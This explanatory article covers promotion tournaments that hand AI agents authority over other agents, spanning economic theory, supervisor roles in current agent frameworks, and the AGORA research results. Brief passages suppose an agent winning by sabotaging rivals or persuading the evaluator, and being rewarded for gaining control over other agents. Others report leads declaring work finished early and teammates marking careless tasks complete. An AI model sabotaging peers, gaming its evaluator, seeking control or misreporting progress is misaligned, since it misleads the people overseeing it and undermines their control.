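# Promotion tournaments that grant AI agents authority over other agents

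## What a promotion tournament among AI agents is

A promotion tournament is a contest for a position of authority. Several contestants do comparable work, an evaluator ranks the results, and the winner takes charge of the others. Firms have long filled management posts in roughly this way, and economists have modelled the practice since the late 1970s. Many AI systems now consist of several agents, one of which directs the rest. In mainstream frameworks, the developer specifies that agent in the configuration before the system runs. Developers can instead hold a promotion tournament and give the role to the agent with the best measured performance.

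### Agents, orchestrators and subagents

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model reads its instructions and a record of what has happened so far, then chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a command. Surrounding software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which chooses again. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this software the "harness and scaffold". The software supplies the tools, any planning aids and any memory.

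Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes the review of a proposed change to a shared codebase. One agent, the orchestrator, gives each of four subagents a different check: whether the change has security holes, whether tests cover the new code, whether the style is right, and whether the change fits the architecture. Each subagent works in its own context window (the text a model can take into account at once), returns its report and terminates. The orchestrator then combines the four reports into one review. If the security subagent finds a login flaw that bears on the architecture check, the architecture subagent learns of it only if the orchestrator sees the connection and passes the finding on.

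A supervisor is any agent with authority over other agents, and an orchestrator is one kind. Some other supervisors let their workers communicate directly. In agent teams in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, one session leads, assigns tasks and combines the results, but the teammates can also message one another.

An orchestrator differs from its subagents mostly in its permissions. In the usual arrangement, which *MS-Eval* (2026) describes for a benchmark of delegation, only the main agent has the tools that start other agents, and each subagent has one subtask and a short list of tools. The orchestrator and its subagents can all run on the same model. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a subagent that a user defines in Claude Code runs by default on the same model as the conversation that starts it. Promoting an agent can therefore mean giving the same model new instructions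 and a few extra tools, which a program can do between batches of work.

### The powers that make up authority

A supervisor's authority is a bundle of separate powers, and a designer can hand over some and hold back others. Six of them matter for a promotion tournament:

- The supervisor can assign work, deciding which agent does which part of a task.
- It can reject work and require another attempt.
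- It can allot compute, for example by choosing which model an agent runs on, how many steps it may take and how much effort it may spend on reasoning.
- It can rewrite other agents' instructions.
- It can add agents to the team or remove them.
- It can score the next contest, and so influence who supervises afterwards.

Existing systems combine these powers in different ways. The orchestrator in *AOrchestra* (2026) creates subagents on demand and specifies each one's instructions, context, tools and model. When it delegates a task, it therefore assigns work, gives instructions, allots compute and adds an agent all at once. Claude Code separates these powers more. The file that defines a subagent has separate fields for its instructions, tools, model, effort level and maximum number of turns, and the subagent can start its own subagents only if it has the tool to do so. A person can set most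 of these fields in advance, which leaves the supervising agent with less to decide.

The power to assign work can itself be divided. In *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026), a planner splits the task into subtasks without knowing who the workers are, and another component matches workers to subtasks. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) plans the whole task in one layer and coordinates the workers on each piece in another. The winner of a tournament could therefore get the right to choose who does what, while a fixed planner still decides what needs doing.

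*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) isolates the effect of the power to reject work. Teams of five agents wrote business reports about 43 laptops. Each laptop got one report from a team whose Manager could send a worker's output back, at most twice per run, and one from a team whose Manager could only comment. Roles, tools, models and data stayed the same. A panel of five language models, rather than people who use such reports, rated the comment-only teams' reports slightly higher for usefulness (4.72 against 4.62 out of 5) and for clarity. The teams whose Manager could reject work also used 51.5% more tokens, the units of text that models process. Their first drafts matched the other teams' finished reports on measures of the text such as the density of hedging words, which suggests that revision caused the loss in quality.

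Scoring the next contest is a different kind of power because it concerns who holds the post rather than how the work gets done. A supervisor with that power judges the agents that could replace it.

### Contestants, measure, ranking rule and prize

Four things define a promotion tournament: who competes, what the evaluator measures, how the measurements turn into a ranking, and what the winner gets.

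Suppose five coding agents, A to E, each attempt the same 20 programming tasks. The measure is the number of tasks on which an agent's code passes the tests, the ranking rule puts the highest number first, and the prize is supervising the other four agents on the next batch. If A solves 15 tasks, B 14, C 13, D 12 and E 11, A becomes the supervisor. B works under A just as E does, despite solving only one task fewer than A.

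The contest is a tournament in the economists' sense because the margin of victory doesn't matter. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1979) models a contest in which the winner's and loser's prizes are fixed in advance and awarded by rank alone. Each contestant's output is the sum of a part that the contestant controls and a part that is luck.

Luck can strongly affect which of the five coding agents wins. An agent that solves 65% of such tasks in the long run averages 13 out of 20, but if the tasks are independent, its score has a standard deviation of about 2.1 tasks, twice A's lead over B. If all five agents were equally good at that level, the top score would average about 15.4, and the evaluator would promote one of them for being lucky. The rule must also cover ties. In *Evolve Together, Fall into Place*, Hwang, Choi and Lee (2026) hand over the chair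 of their agent teams only to a sole top scorer.

According to *Robust Tournaments* (2025), rank-based rewards are common where output is noisy but relative performance is easy to observe. On coding tasks, the evaluator also has an absolute count for each agent and could reward every agent that reaches a threshold, but it ranks them because there is only one post to fill.

The AI case differs most from the textbook one in its prize. Lazear and Rosen had money in mind, and considered a vice-president whose salary may triple on the day of promotion to president. Since nobody's skills triple in a day, they explained the raise by its effect on everyone in more junior positions. A firm can increase a cash prize without changing the president's job. When the prize is authority, increasing it also changes what the winner does. For example, if the designer lets A cut B's compute as well as choose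 B's tasks, the prize grows, but the next batch of work also runs differently.

### Tournaments that promote nobody

Some AI systems run tournaments between ideas instead of agents. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that generates scientific hypotheses, compares them in a tournament and gives each an Elo rating, a running score based on wins and losses, as in chess. Feedback from the comparisons guides the next hypotheses. A Supervisor agent allocates resources to the worker agents and keeps that role whichever hypothesis wins. *CytoCoScientist* (2026), a system for biology, uses Elo ratings to pick four hypotheses per round for testing against patient data. Neither system gives an agent more power when its hypothesis ranks first.

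Most voting among agents also gives the winner no authority over the others. In one scheme from *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026), agents discuss a problem, write their own solutions and vote for an agent. The vote only decides whose solution becomes the group's answer.

In the Leader Election Game in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents choose a leader by discussion and votes. The winner becomes the group's only direct channel to humans and relays human orders to the other agents. Although this is a real post, the election is not a promotion tournament because it doesn't rank the agents' work.

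### How a prize can matter to an AI

A vice-president presumably wants a president's salary, but an AI agent may not want anything comparable, and for many agents a promotion would not even make sense. For example, the style-checking subagent in the code review returns its report and terminates. It has no next batch and no memory of earlier reviews, and the job doesn't change its weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Coming first or last among the four subagents therefore makes no difference to it. A prize can affect such an agent only through its prompt, through something that persists between rounds, or through training.

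The prompt is the most direct of these channels. A language model's output depends on the text in front of it, so a sentence announcing that the top scorer will supervise the others can change how an agent works, even if the agent will terminate before the next batch begins. In the Leader Election Game, the agents learn about the leader's powers through the prompt. Agachan and colleagues' Manager could not punish a worker that ignored it, so they attribute any compliance to the way models respond to authoritative instructions. Text about a supervisory post might work similarly, by evoking the behaviour that accompanies ambition in the human writing the model learned from. Experiments are needed to find out whether such text makes an agent work harder, or has any effect at all.

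Persistence means that something about the agent carries over from one batch to the next. Anthropic distinguishes subagents, which stop after one bounded job, from teammates, which keep working across many assignments and build up knowledge of their part of the work. In Claude Code, even a short-lived subagent can have a memory directory that survives between conversations. Claude Code adds the start of the main notes file, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, to the subagent's instructions each time it runs. With this setup, agent A in the coding contest would in effect be a file of instructions and a folder of notes. If the notes record that A won the last contest and ran the last batch, later runs of A can act on that, even though the designer never mentioned a prize.

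A lasting role can have an effect without any notes. If A's instructions and tools stay in the system because A won, then whatever made A win stays too. But a lasting role exists only where a designer has created one. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) argues that an AI agent's role is a function that the task context activates, and that an agent can switch freely from architect to analyst. On that view, A has no role to keep once the batch ends.

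Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. A program scores the model's attempts and adjusts its weights to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. *E³-Orch* (2026) trains an orchestrator this way to plan, delegate to other agents and decide when to stop, and the orchestrator in *AOrchestra* can also learn from past experience. In both, the agent being trained is the orchestrator from the start, so there is no promotion to reinforce. A developer could add a promotion, on purpose or by accident, by running the five-agent contest during training and counting the team's later results under A towards the scores for A's earlier attempts. Behaviour that leads to promotion would then become more common in the model, even if no prompt mentioned the post and no agent kept a memory.

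More than one channel can operate at once, but evidence about one does not carry over to the others. Researchers who tell a model with fixed weights about a prize learn how it reacts to the text, but not how long training on such contests would change it.

### What the arrangement puts in question

*Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) explains that human firms use promotion both to assign people to posts and to reward effort. These purposes can conflict, because the best salesperson may not make the best manager. For the five coding agents, this raises the questions of whether the prospect of the post makes them do better on the 20 tasks, and whether a top score on those tasks predicts that an agent will supervise well.

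Agent A can finish ahead of agent B by writing better code or by sabotaging B's, and the ranking would be the same either way. A might also put its effort into persuading the evaluator. If the contest is part of training, there is also the question, which extends beyond any single contest, of what a model learns when it is rewarded for gaining control over other agents.

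## How current agent frameworks assign authority

Anthropic, OpenAI, LangChain and CrewAI all publish software for running several agents together, but none documents a promotion tournament. The supervisor is usually the agent the user started with or one a developer named in the code. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, observed in March that coding agents now widely support delegating to subagents.

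### Who gets the post

In Claude Code, the supervisor is the agent in the main conversation, where the user types. It starts a subagent when a task matches that subagent's description. It writes the task message and can choose the subagent's model. It can also redirect, stop and later resume the subagent.

A Claude Code user can put a different agent in charge of the main conversation. According to Anthropic, a command-line option starts a session in which the main thread takes on a subagent's instructions, tool restrictions and model, and one line in a project's settings makes that the default. An agent that had worked as a code-reviewing subagent could therefore run the main conversation. This is the closest thing to a promotion in Claude Code, and a person makes the change.

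In Claude Code, a subagent can also gain authority by starting its own subagents, by default up to three layers below the main conversation. Ordinary subagents in the bottom layer don't have the tool for starting agents. A reviewer, for example, might start one verifier for each problem it finds. It then supervises those verifiers but has no authority over the other reviewers working alongside it.

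In Claude Code, the main conversation has less authority than the user. A message from one agent to another does not count as the user's approval of an action that needs permission, and it cannot change the recipient's permission settings or configuration. When a subagent returns its report, Claude Code adds a header stating that any instructions or approvals in the report are the subagent's own words.

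Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, divides the work in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, Codex starts the subagents, passes on follow-up instructions, waits for the results and closes the agents' threads. The main agent keeps the requirements, the decisions and the final output. Codex delegates when the user asks it to, or when the project's instructions call for it. In ChatGPT Work, which runs agents on OpenAI's side instead of the user's computer, users can give the main agent more authority by choosing a setting called Ultra. The main agent can then delegate unasked when parallel agents would noticeably improve speed or quality.

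In OpenAI's Agents API, developers choose whether to allow delegation when they create a session. If they allow it, the main agent gets tools to create, message, wait for and interrupt subagents, and by default it can run six at once. Later changes to a stored agent's settings affect only new sessions. The subagents share the main agent's files and inherit its credentials for many outside services. The main agent has little access that they lack, so its advantage over them is mostly that it can start and interrupt agents.

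OpenAI also offers the Agents SDK, a code library in which a developer writes a manager agent and lists the specialist agents it can call as tools. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends this arrangement when one agent should stay responsible for the final answer. It tells developers to start with a single agent and add specialists only when they materially help.

LangChain, the company behind the open-source libraries LangChain and LangGraph, recommends much the same design and calls the main agent a supervisor. The supervisor decides which subagent to call, what information to give it and how to combine the results. It need not be the most capable agent in the system. LangChain notes that the subagents may have exactly the same capabilities as the supervisor, which then delegates to keep long side tasks out of its own context window.

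CrewAI, another open-source framework, imitates a company most openly. By default, its agents carry out tasks in a fixed order. In its hierarchical process, a manager assigns tasks according to the other agents' roles and capabilities, reviews their output and judges whether each task is complete. CrewAI's *Processes* explains that the developer must supply either a manager agent or a language model from which CrewAI creates a manager automatically. The sample code in CrewAI's *Hierarchical Process* gives the manager a backstory as "an experienced project manager". A firm might appoint a manager because of such experience, but here the developer writes it into the prompt.

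| Framework | Who supervises | What the supervisor can do | Whether the post can change hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code subagents | The main conversation; a subagent supervises any subagents that it starts | Start, instruct, stop and resume subagents; choose their models | A user can start a session with another agent in charge |
| Claude Code agent teams | The session that starts the teammates | Start teammates, create and assign tasks, request shutdowns | No |
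| Codex | The main agent | Start and redirect subagents, wait for results, close threads | No documented transfer |
| OpenAI Agents API | The main agent of a session with delegation switched on | Create, message, wait for and interrupt subagents | No documented transfer |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | The manager that a developer writes | Call specialists as tools; write the final answer | A handoff can move the conversation to another agent |
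| LangChain and LangGraph | The main agent that a developer writes | Choose subagents and their inputs; combine results | A handoff can change the active agent |
| CrewAI hierarchical process | A manager that the developer supplies or CrewAI creates | Assign tasks, review output, judge completion | The developer sets the manager when creating the crew |

### Claude Code agent teams

Agent teams come closest to a human team. Anthropic still labels the feature experimental and leaves it off by default. Once a user turns it on, a request such as "spawn three teammates" creates a team, and the session that received the request becomes the lead.

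A session can also become a lead without anyone asking for a team. Claude sometimes names a helper so that it can message the helper later. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains that when agent teams are switched on, Claude Code launches a named helper as a teammate instead of an ordinary subagent. The main session therefore becomes the team's lead.

Unless the user specifies otherwise, the lead decides how many teammates to start. It gives each one a name and an opening prompt, and it divides the job into tasks on a shared list. A teammate loads the project's general instructions but not the lead's conversation with the user, so its information about what the user wants comes mainly from what the lead chose to write down. Anthropic suggests three to five teammates for most jobs, with five or six tasks each.

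Once the team is running, the lead has limited authority over its teammates. It can assign them tasks, but they can also claim unassigned ones. Teammates can message each other directly, and the user can message any of them without going through the lead.

To dismiss a teammate, the lead must send a shutdown request, and the teammate either exits or refuses with an explanation. The user can stop any teammate outright by selecting it and pressing a key, even if it has refused the lead's request.

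Claude Code approves teammates' plans automatically rather than leaving the decision to the lead. To make a teammate plan before it edits anything, a user first puts the lead into plan mode, in which agents can read files but not change them. A teammate that starts in this mode writes a plan and sends the lead a request for approval. Claude Code grants the request in the lead's session as soon as it arrives, before the lead has reviewed the plan, so users can't rely on the lead to catch a bad plan at this stage. The teammate's later edits and commands still go through the usual permission checks.

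Permission requests also appear in the lead's session, but the user answers them. Claude Code tells each agent when a message comes from another session rather than from the user. A teammate denied an action cannot get around the denial by asking another agent to do it. In auto mode, a classifier decides many permission requests in the user's place. It also reads every message between agents before delivery and can block any of them, including the lead's shutdown requests.

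Agachan and colleagues gave the Manager in their experiment the power to reject finished work, but a script outside the team can do this instead. A user can install one that runs whenever a teammate marks a task complete and blocks the completion if, say, the tests fail. The script applies the same rule to every teammate, and the lead takes no part in the decision.

Under "Limitations", Anthropic states that the main Claude Code session leads for its whole lifetime and adds, "You can't promote a teammate to lead or transfer leadership." Teammates cannot start their own teams, and a session can have only one team. Claude Code keeps a file that lists the members and marks one as the lead, but it overwrites any manual edits.

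A user can replace a teammate that works poorly in the middle of a job, but replacing a poor lead requires starting a new session. If a teammate stops after an error, Anthropic advises the user to give it further instructions or start a replacement. Leads sometimes declare the job finished while tasks remain, or start doing the tasks themselves instead of waiting for their teammates. In those cases, Anthropic advises the user to tell the lead to keep going or to wait.

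One of Anthropic's suggested uses resembles a tournament. A user whose app closes after a single message asks for five teammates to investigate different explanations and try to disprove each other's. The surviving explanation goes into the findings document, but the teammate that proposed it gets no authority over the other four. Similarly, no agent in Google's Co-Scientist gains power when a hypothesis wins.

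### Handoffs

In a handoff, one agent passes control of a conversation to another. For example, when a customer asks a company's support service for a refund, a triage agent calls a tool that transfers the conversation to a refund agent. LangChain explains that in LangGraph, this tool changes a stored variable such as `active_agent`, and the software sends the customer's next message to the agent named there. LangChain credits OpenAI with the term "handoff", and AgentScope's *Handoffs* recommends the same mechanism for sales and customer support.

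*Handoff Tool*, part of the software company Docker's documentation for its agent system, contrasts a tool for delegation with one for handoff. An agent that delegates a subtask keeps control, collecting the result and answering the user itself. A handoff changes the session so that the receiving agent continues with the user directly.

A handoff gives a new agent control of the conversation, but it is not a promotion. The refund agent receives the conversation because the customer asked about a refund, not because anyone compared its work with the billing agent's. The transfer gives it no authority over the billing or triage agent. It can pass the conversation on only if a developer has allowed it to, and in Docker's system only to an agent in the same configuration file.

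After a handoff, the receiving agent can stay active for later requests. In an example from LangChain's *Multi-agent*, a user asks an assistant to buy coffee and then asks again. With handoffs, the coffee agent is still active when the second request arrives, so the two requests take five model calls. With a supervisor that calls the coffee agent as a tool, they take eight, because the supervisor handles each request from the start.

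A supervisor becomes more efficient than handoffs when a task needs several specialists at once. To compare three programming languages, a supervisor can consult three subagents in parallel, using five model calls and about 9,000 tokens by LangChain's count. With handoffs, the specialists have to take turns, which requires at least seven calls and more than 14,000 tokens. Each specialist controls the conversation during its turn but can't assign work to the others.

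The boundary is less clear if the receiving agent has subagents of its own. When it takes over the conversation, it also gains control of those subagents, so the supervisor role has in effect moved while the system was running. The developer still decided beforehand which agents would have subagents, and the topic of the request still triggers the handoff. An older LangChain package used handoff tools to build supervisors that routed work among other agents. LangChain no longer actively maintains the package and tells developers to have a main agent call its workers as tools instead.

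### Standing orchestrators that users build

Most of these supervisors last for one session or task. Some users build supervisors from the same parts that stay in charge of a whole project for weeks.

*Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (Groth, 2026) describes a system in which one agent coordinates others. Groth is the only person at Cindori, a company that makes Mac apps, and used to run several coding agents at once and copy information between them by hand. In summer 2026, Codex added a way for one thread to start other threads and send them messages. Groth then set up one orchestrator per project, with the rule that it does not build anything. The orchestrator creates a thread for each piece of work, coordinates the threads and brings Groth the questions that need a decision. It also keeps a list of current priorities on GitHub, a site for storing and discussing code, so the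 list survives when a conversation ends.

The system later grew into a hierarchy with several levels. Apps such as Backdrop and Sensei each have an orchestrator, as do areas such as customer support. Another orchestrator above these passes new work to the right area, follows up on stalled work and sends Groth a digest each morning. Agents called "owners" work below the orchestrators. Each owner is responsible for one result, such as a repaired bug, and works on a separate copy of the code. A fresh agent reviews an owner's changes before they go into the product.

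None of these orchestrators was promoted from owner. Groth created the two jobs separately. An orchestrator does no building, so its record can't be compared with an owner's. An owner that fixed every bug on the first attempt would finish its job, and the next bug would go to a new owner.

The orchestrators have a more secure position than the lead of a Claude Code agent team, because their post outlives any one task and they work from written notes. This gives the system the persistence a prize would need to affect later behaviour, but agents do not compete for the post. Groth can change an orchestrator's instructions or model at any time, and personally decides on direction and spending.

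### What performance earns

The documentation supports the general claim that authority in these frameworks comes from configuration. In most of the exceptions, an agent gains authority at runtime for reasons other than good performance. A Claude Code session becomes a lead by naming a helper, a reviewer becomes a supervisor by starting verifiers, and a refund agent takes over a conversation because of its topic. In each case, the permission already existed, and the agent's own action or another agent's activated it.

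When a teammate in a Claude Code team finishes a task, it can claim the next available one, so a fast teammate completes more tasks than a slow one. This rewards speed, but it rewards quality only if something checks the results. A careless teammate that marks its tasks complete after a few minutes would claim more tasks than a careful one, unless the user had installed a script to stop it.

A supervisor agent chooses subagents based more on how developers describe them than on what they have achieved. Claude Code decides when to delegate by comparing the task with the description in each subagent's file, and Anthropic advises developers to include a phrase such as "use proactively" in the description if they want a subagent to get more work. LangChain calls names and descriptions "prompting levers" and tells developers to choose them carefully. A mediocre subagent with an inviting description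 could therefore receive more tasks than a better one with a vague description.

Frameworks differ in whether the agent that assigns work has a record of past results. LangChain's supervisor keeps track of the whole conversation, so it could switch away from a subagent that keeps returning poor answers. A router, which LangChain distinguishes from a supervisor, is usually a single step that classifies a request and passes it on without tracking the conversation, so it would send the next request to the same subagent despite the poor answers.

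Developers could add a promotion tournament with little new code. CrewAI takes the manager as a parameter, LangGraph reads the active agent from a variable, and Claude Code can read the main agent from a settings file. A script could run a contest and write the top scorer's name into any of these places before the next batch of work. In Claude Code agent teams, the lead is fixed for the session, so the change would have to wait for a new one, but a batch can easily be a session. Hwang and colleagues have already automated a similar rule, in which a sole top scorer becomes the team's chair.

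*The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) reports that managing agents still relies on expert intuition and trial and error, with developers adjusting the design by hand from one run to the next. On 23 difficult research-level mathematics problems, the model GPT-6.1 Sol solved 35% when its agents worked independently, 57% when they worked in teams of four, and 78% when they worked in phases, with agents first exploring alternatives and a team then checking each promising answer. Since the model was the same throughout, the improvement came from how the agents were organised, and this improvement gives no reason to prefer one agent over another as supervisor.

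### Choosing a model for the lead

Performance affects authority more directly when a person decides which model should lead. In its guide to Codex subagents, OpenAI recommends GPT-5.6 for demanding agents because it is best at long, loosely specified work that involves planning, using tools and checking results. It recommends a faster and cheaper version, GPT-5.6 Terra, for lighter work such as searching code and reporting back to the main agent.

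Some users make the same distinction between the supervisor and its subagents. A post in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context* gives settings for a main agent that runs at the Ultra level and delegates on its own initiative. Its subagents run one level lower, at Max, which does not include proactive delegation. The post also gives a cheaper variant in which the subagents run on GPT-5.6 Terra.

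Groth based this choice on a trial. Groth had used orchestrators in Codex for about a month when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and then moved the workflow to Claude Code. Groth credits the new model with the improvement that followed, saying it delegated, followed up with the other agents and kept the priorities straight. The Backdrop app received 65, 92 and 82 commits (saved sets of code changes) in the three weeks from September 7, and 1,516 in the week of October 5, the first full week after the move.

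Those numbers cannot show that Opus 5.5 is a better supervisor. Groth replaced both the agents that wrote the code and the ones that directed them, so the increase could have come from better workers. Commits also vary in size. Before using orchestrators, Groth often went a day or more without committing, and a team of agents that saves its work more often would produce more commits for the same progress. Groth's impression of how the orchestrators behaved is more relevant evidence about their supervision than the number of commits, though it comes from only one user.

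Choices like these are much like a promotion tournament. Suppose a developer compares the coding scores of five models, makes the highest scorer the orchestrator and uses two of the others as subagents. The models are the contestants, and the prize is authority over two of the losers. This contest reopens whenever a company releases a new model, so it is slower than an automatic contest, which could finish between two batches of work.

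The resemblance is weaker in practice, partly because scores are only one consideration. A developer may give simple subtasks to a cheaper model even if the expensive model would do them slightly better. The subagent's lower position then reflects its price more than its rank. Some losing models are also removed from the system. Groth moved the whole workflow to Claude instead of putting the Codex agents under Opus 5.5, so the winner gained authority over other copies of itself.

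A developer's choice of lead model fills a post, but it can reward effort, the other purpose of promotion in Benson and colleagues' account, only if contestants can learn about the post while they are competing. A model answering benchmark questions normally has no information about which developers will later use the scores, or for what, so the prospect of a supervisory post does not increase its effort.

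The companies that train the models have that information, and they earn money when developers choose their products. If orchestration brings in customers, a company has a reason to train its next model to delegate well. Groth suspects that something like this explains the strength of Opus 5.5, because a week before its release Anthropic had relaunched Projects, a feature in which one thread coordinates several parallel agents. Groth is a user guessing about Anthropic's priorities, but competition for the lead role could change models in this way even though no model knows about it, because the company can respond to the incentive by changing how it trains them.

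For now, human choice selects agents much as a tournament would, only more slowly, but its incentives act on companies. The evaluator also decides what to measure. Groth judged Opus 5.5 as an orchestrator by having it orchestrate, whereas a developer who relies on coding scores chooses an orchestrator by how well it codes.

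## Research systems in which performance earns authority

Hwang and colleagues' rule for transferring the chair is part of AGORA, a research system for teams of agents that revise their own instructions between batches of work. AGORA is the clearest example of a promotion tournament among AI agents. Most other systems that rank agents reward the best ones with something other than authority, such as a place on the team, more work or copies of themselves.

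### AGORA's teams

Every AGORA team has an orchestrator, called the chair, and several specialists. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web research, the chair is a planner that directs a web agent, a file agent and an answer agent. On LoCoBench, a benchmark of programming tasks in large codebases, the planner directs a developer and four readers. On OfficeQA Pro, where questions require calculations from figures in long Treasury bulletins, the planner directs two readers, a calculator and an answer agent.

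Hwang and colleagues built teams from a weak and a strong model in the Qwen family. Working alone, the weak model solved 20.8% of the GAIA tasks, 54.5% of LoCoBench and 2.7% of OfficeQA Pro, while the strong model solved 51.7%, 73.1% and 28.5%. Some teams used only the weak model, some used only the strong one, and some mixed the two. Mixed teams used the strong model only in the role that limits the team most (the web agent, the developer or the two OfficeQA readers) and the weak model in every other role, including the planner.

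Each team evolves under one of four conditions. With no structure, agents write no notes about each other and the team keeps every proposed change, subject to a later check. Under collaboration, agents share freely and review each other's proposals. Under conformity, a permanent chair decides alone. Competition is the only condition in which a different agent can take over as chair.

### One iteration under competition

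1. The team works through a batch of 17 or 20 tasks. For each task, the chair starts the specialists it wants and submits the final answer. A session that exceeds 15 minutes or 100 messages counts as a failure.
2. Each agent learns from the batch, by one of three methods. In SkillOpt, the strong model reads the agent's graded attempts and revises a document of advice in its prompt. The revision takes effect only if it clearly helps on 20 validation tasks, for example by raising the number solved from 10 to 12. MemRL gives each agent a bank of notes on past tasks, with values that rise when the team succeeds using them and fall when it fails. In Meta-Team, each agent edits its own instructions after every task.
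3. Agents write memos on the strengths and weaknesses of the teammates they worked with. They see how their scores compare, and their instructions are to share as little as possible. Teammates can object before a memo becomes final.
4. The chair proposes changes to the team, such as adding a role or rewriting an agent's prompt. The others can send suggestions and comments, but the chair decides which proposals to keep, up to two added or removed roles and two sets of edits.
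5. The old team and the changed team attempt the same 20 validation tasks. If the old team solves 10, the changes stand unless the new one solves eight or fewer. The check is lenient because rerunning an unchanged team gives a different result on about a third of the tasks.
6. The agent with the sole highest score becomes the chair for the next iteration. If there is a tie, the current chair stays.

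SkillOpt and MemRL teams go through four iterations, but Meta-Team runs have only one, so a new chair's first tasks in those runs are the final test tasks.

The new chair receives the tasks, starts and stops the other agents, and submits the answers. It also gains the right to read the whole team's memos and decide on changes to the team. It keeps its old job, so a promoted web agent still searches the web, and it can call on the former chair to plan. A script scores the next contest, but the chair can influence the contest by deciding which agents join which tasks.

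### What the score measures

The agents in AGORA do different jobs, so the script cannot compare them on a common task. It scores each agent by the whole team's results instead. Under Meta-Team, an agent's score is the team's success rate on the training tasks the agent took part in. Under SkillOpt, it is a similar rate on the validation tasks, measured with the agent's current advice document. Under MemRL, it is the average value of the agent's notes, which also depends on whether the team succeeded.

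The planner joins every task while it is the chair, so under Meta-Team its score is the team's overall success rate. The planner and a specialist get the same mark for any session they share, so the specialist can outscore the planner only by being absent from sessions that fail, not by doing better work in the shared ones.

In Meta-Team, for example, the mixed GAIA team solved 11 of its 17 training tasks. The web agent had taken part in 16, including all 11 successes, so it scored 69% to the planner's 65% and became chair. The all-weak LoCoBench team solved 10 of 20 tasks. One of its readers had taken part in 19, including all 10 successes, and won by 53% to 50%. Each new chair had sat out only one task, which its team failed. The GAIA team then did better than the same team with no structure, while the LoCoBench team did far worse than its unstructured version.

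Other promotions rested on even less evidence. The score has no minimum sample, so an agent whose only session succeeded has a perfect record, although such extreme records tend to fall later (regression to the mean). Of the 12 chair changes under SkillOpt and Meta-Team, five were based on three tasks or fewer. The GAIA file agent, which joins only 2–9% of sessions before evolution, became chair three times. Under MemRL, one agent became the new chair because its notes had an average value of −0.218, while the runner-up's had an average of −0.220.

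### Which promotions helped

The chair changed 20 times across 16 of the 27 main competition runs. The table compares the final success rate in each of those runs with that of the same kind of team evolving with no structure. A verifier is a role the team had added in an earlier iteration.

| Benchmark | Team | Learning method | Chair passed from the planner to | No structure (%) | Competition (%) |
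|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | All weak | SkillOpt | Verifier | 20.0 | 28.3 |
| GAIA | All weak | MemRL | Answer agent, then file agent | 18.3 | 13.3 |
| GAIA | Mixed | SkillOpt | Web agent (strong) | 51.7 | 74.2 |
| GAIA | Mixed | Meta-Team | Web agent (strong) | 51.7 | 63.3 |
| GAIA | All strong | SkillOpt | File agent | 60.8 | 51.7 |
| GAIA | All strong | Meta-Team | File agent | 61.7 | 43.3 |
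| LoCoBench | All weak | SkillOpt | Verifier | 48.5 | 28.3 |
| LoCoBench | All weak | Meta-Team | A reader | 43.4 | 22.6 |
| LoCoBench | All strong | MemRL | Developer | 64.3 | 83.5 |
| OfficeQA Pro | All weak | SkillOpt | Answer agent | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| OfficeQA Pro | All weak | MemRL | One reader, then the other | 2.2 | 6.5 |
| OfficeQA Pro | Mixed | SkillOpt | Calculator, then answer agent (both weak) | 21.5 | 15.1 |
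| OfficeQA Pro | Mixed | MemRL | Answer agent, then verifier (both weak) | 14.5 | 10.2 |
| OfficeQA Pro | Mixed | Meta-Team | Calculator (weak) | 18.8 | 14.5 |
| OfficeQA Pro | All strong | SkillOpt | Calculator | 35.5 | 33.9 |
| OfficeQA Pro | All strong | MemRL | Calculator | 29.6 | 35.5 |

The mixed GAIA team with SkillOpt had the best result. The web agent became chair after the first iteration, and success on the training questions, which are the same in every GAIA iteration, rose from 58.8% to 94.1%. The team's final score was 74.2%, compared with 49.2% for a strong agent that had evolved alone with the same method.

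As chair, however, the web agent did little supervising. After evolution, the team used an average of 1.38 agents per task, down from 2.76, and made fewer than half as many model calls. The improvement came from removing a weak planner that had been relaying work to a stronger agent. A run like this is unlikely to reveal a Peter principle effect, in which a good worker turns out to be a poor manager, because the winner mostly kept doing the work itself.

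Hwang and colleagues attribute the web agent's large advantage over the same model evolved alone to what it learned from its teammates. Two of the web agent's four revised advice documents passed the validation check, while none of the solo agent's four did. Some of this difference could be luck, since the check is lenient and each agent evolved only once.

A follow-up experiment replaced the weak model on GAIA with a much smaller one, Qwen3.5-2B, which made the planner almost useless as a chair. Before evolution, the team scored 3.3%, and the planner never submitted an answer in about half of the test sessions. Competition with MemRL passed the chair first to the weak answer agent and then to the web agent, which worked alone in nearly every final test session. The team's success rate rose to 65.8%. It stayed below 6% in the other 11 combinations of condition and learning method.

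Competition was much less useful when the planner was strong. When the planner and web agent both ran on the strong model, competition with SkillOpt moved the chair from one to the other and scored 54.2%, compared to 49.2% with no structure. With Meta-Team, competition gave the chair to the weak file agent and scored 44.2%, compared to 56.7% with no structure.

Hwang and colleagues attribute the mixed team's drop from 21.5% to 15.1% on OfficeQA Pro to the promotion of a weak role. But the planner, which was chair before the promotion, ran on the same weak model, so a difference in model ability can't explain the drop. The calculator and answer agent may have had instructions less suited to leading, or other features of competition may have lowered the score. The strong readers might have led better but never became chair.

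The all-weak LoCoBench team's score fell the most, from 52.9% before evolution to 22.6% with Meta-Team. With no structure, it fell about a third as much, to 43.4%. SkillOpt led to a drop similar to Meta-Team's after a verifier became chair based on a single task. With MemRL, the planner remained chair and the team scored 49.8%, which suggests that the promotions caused much of the decline.

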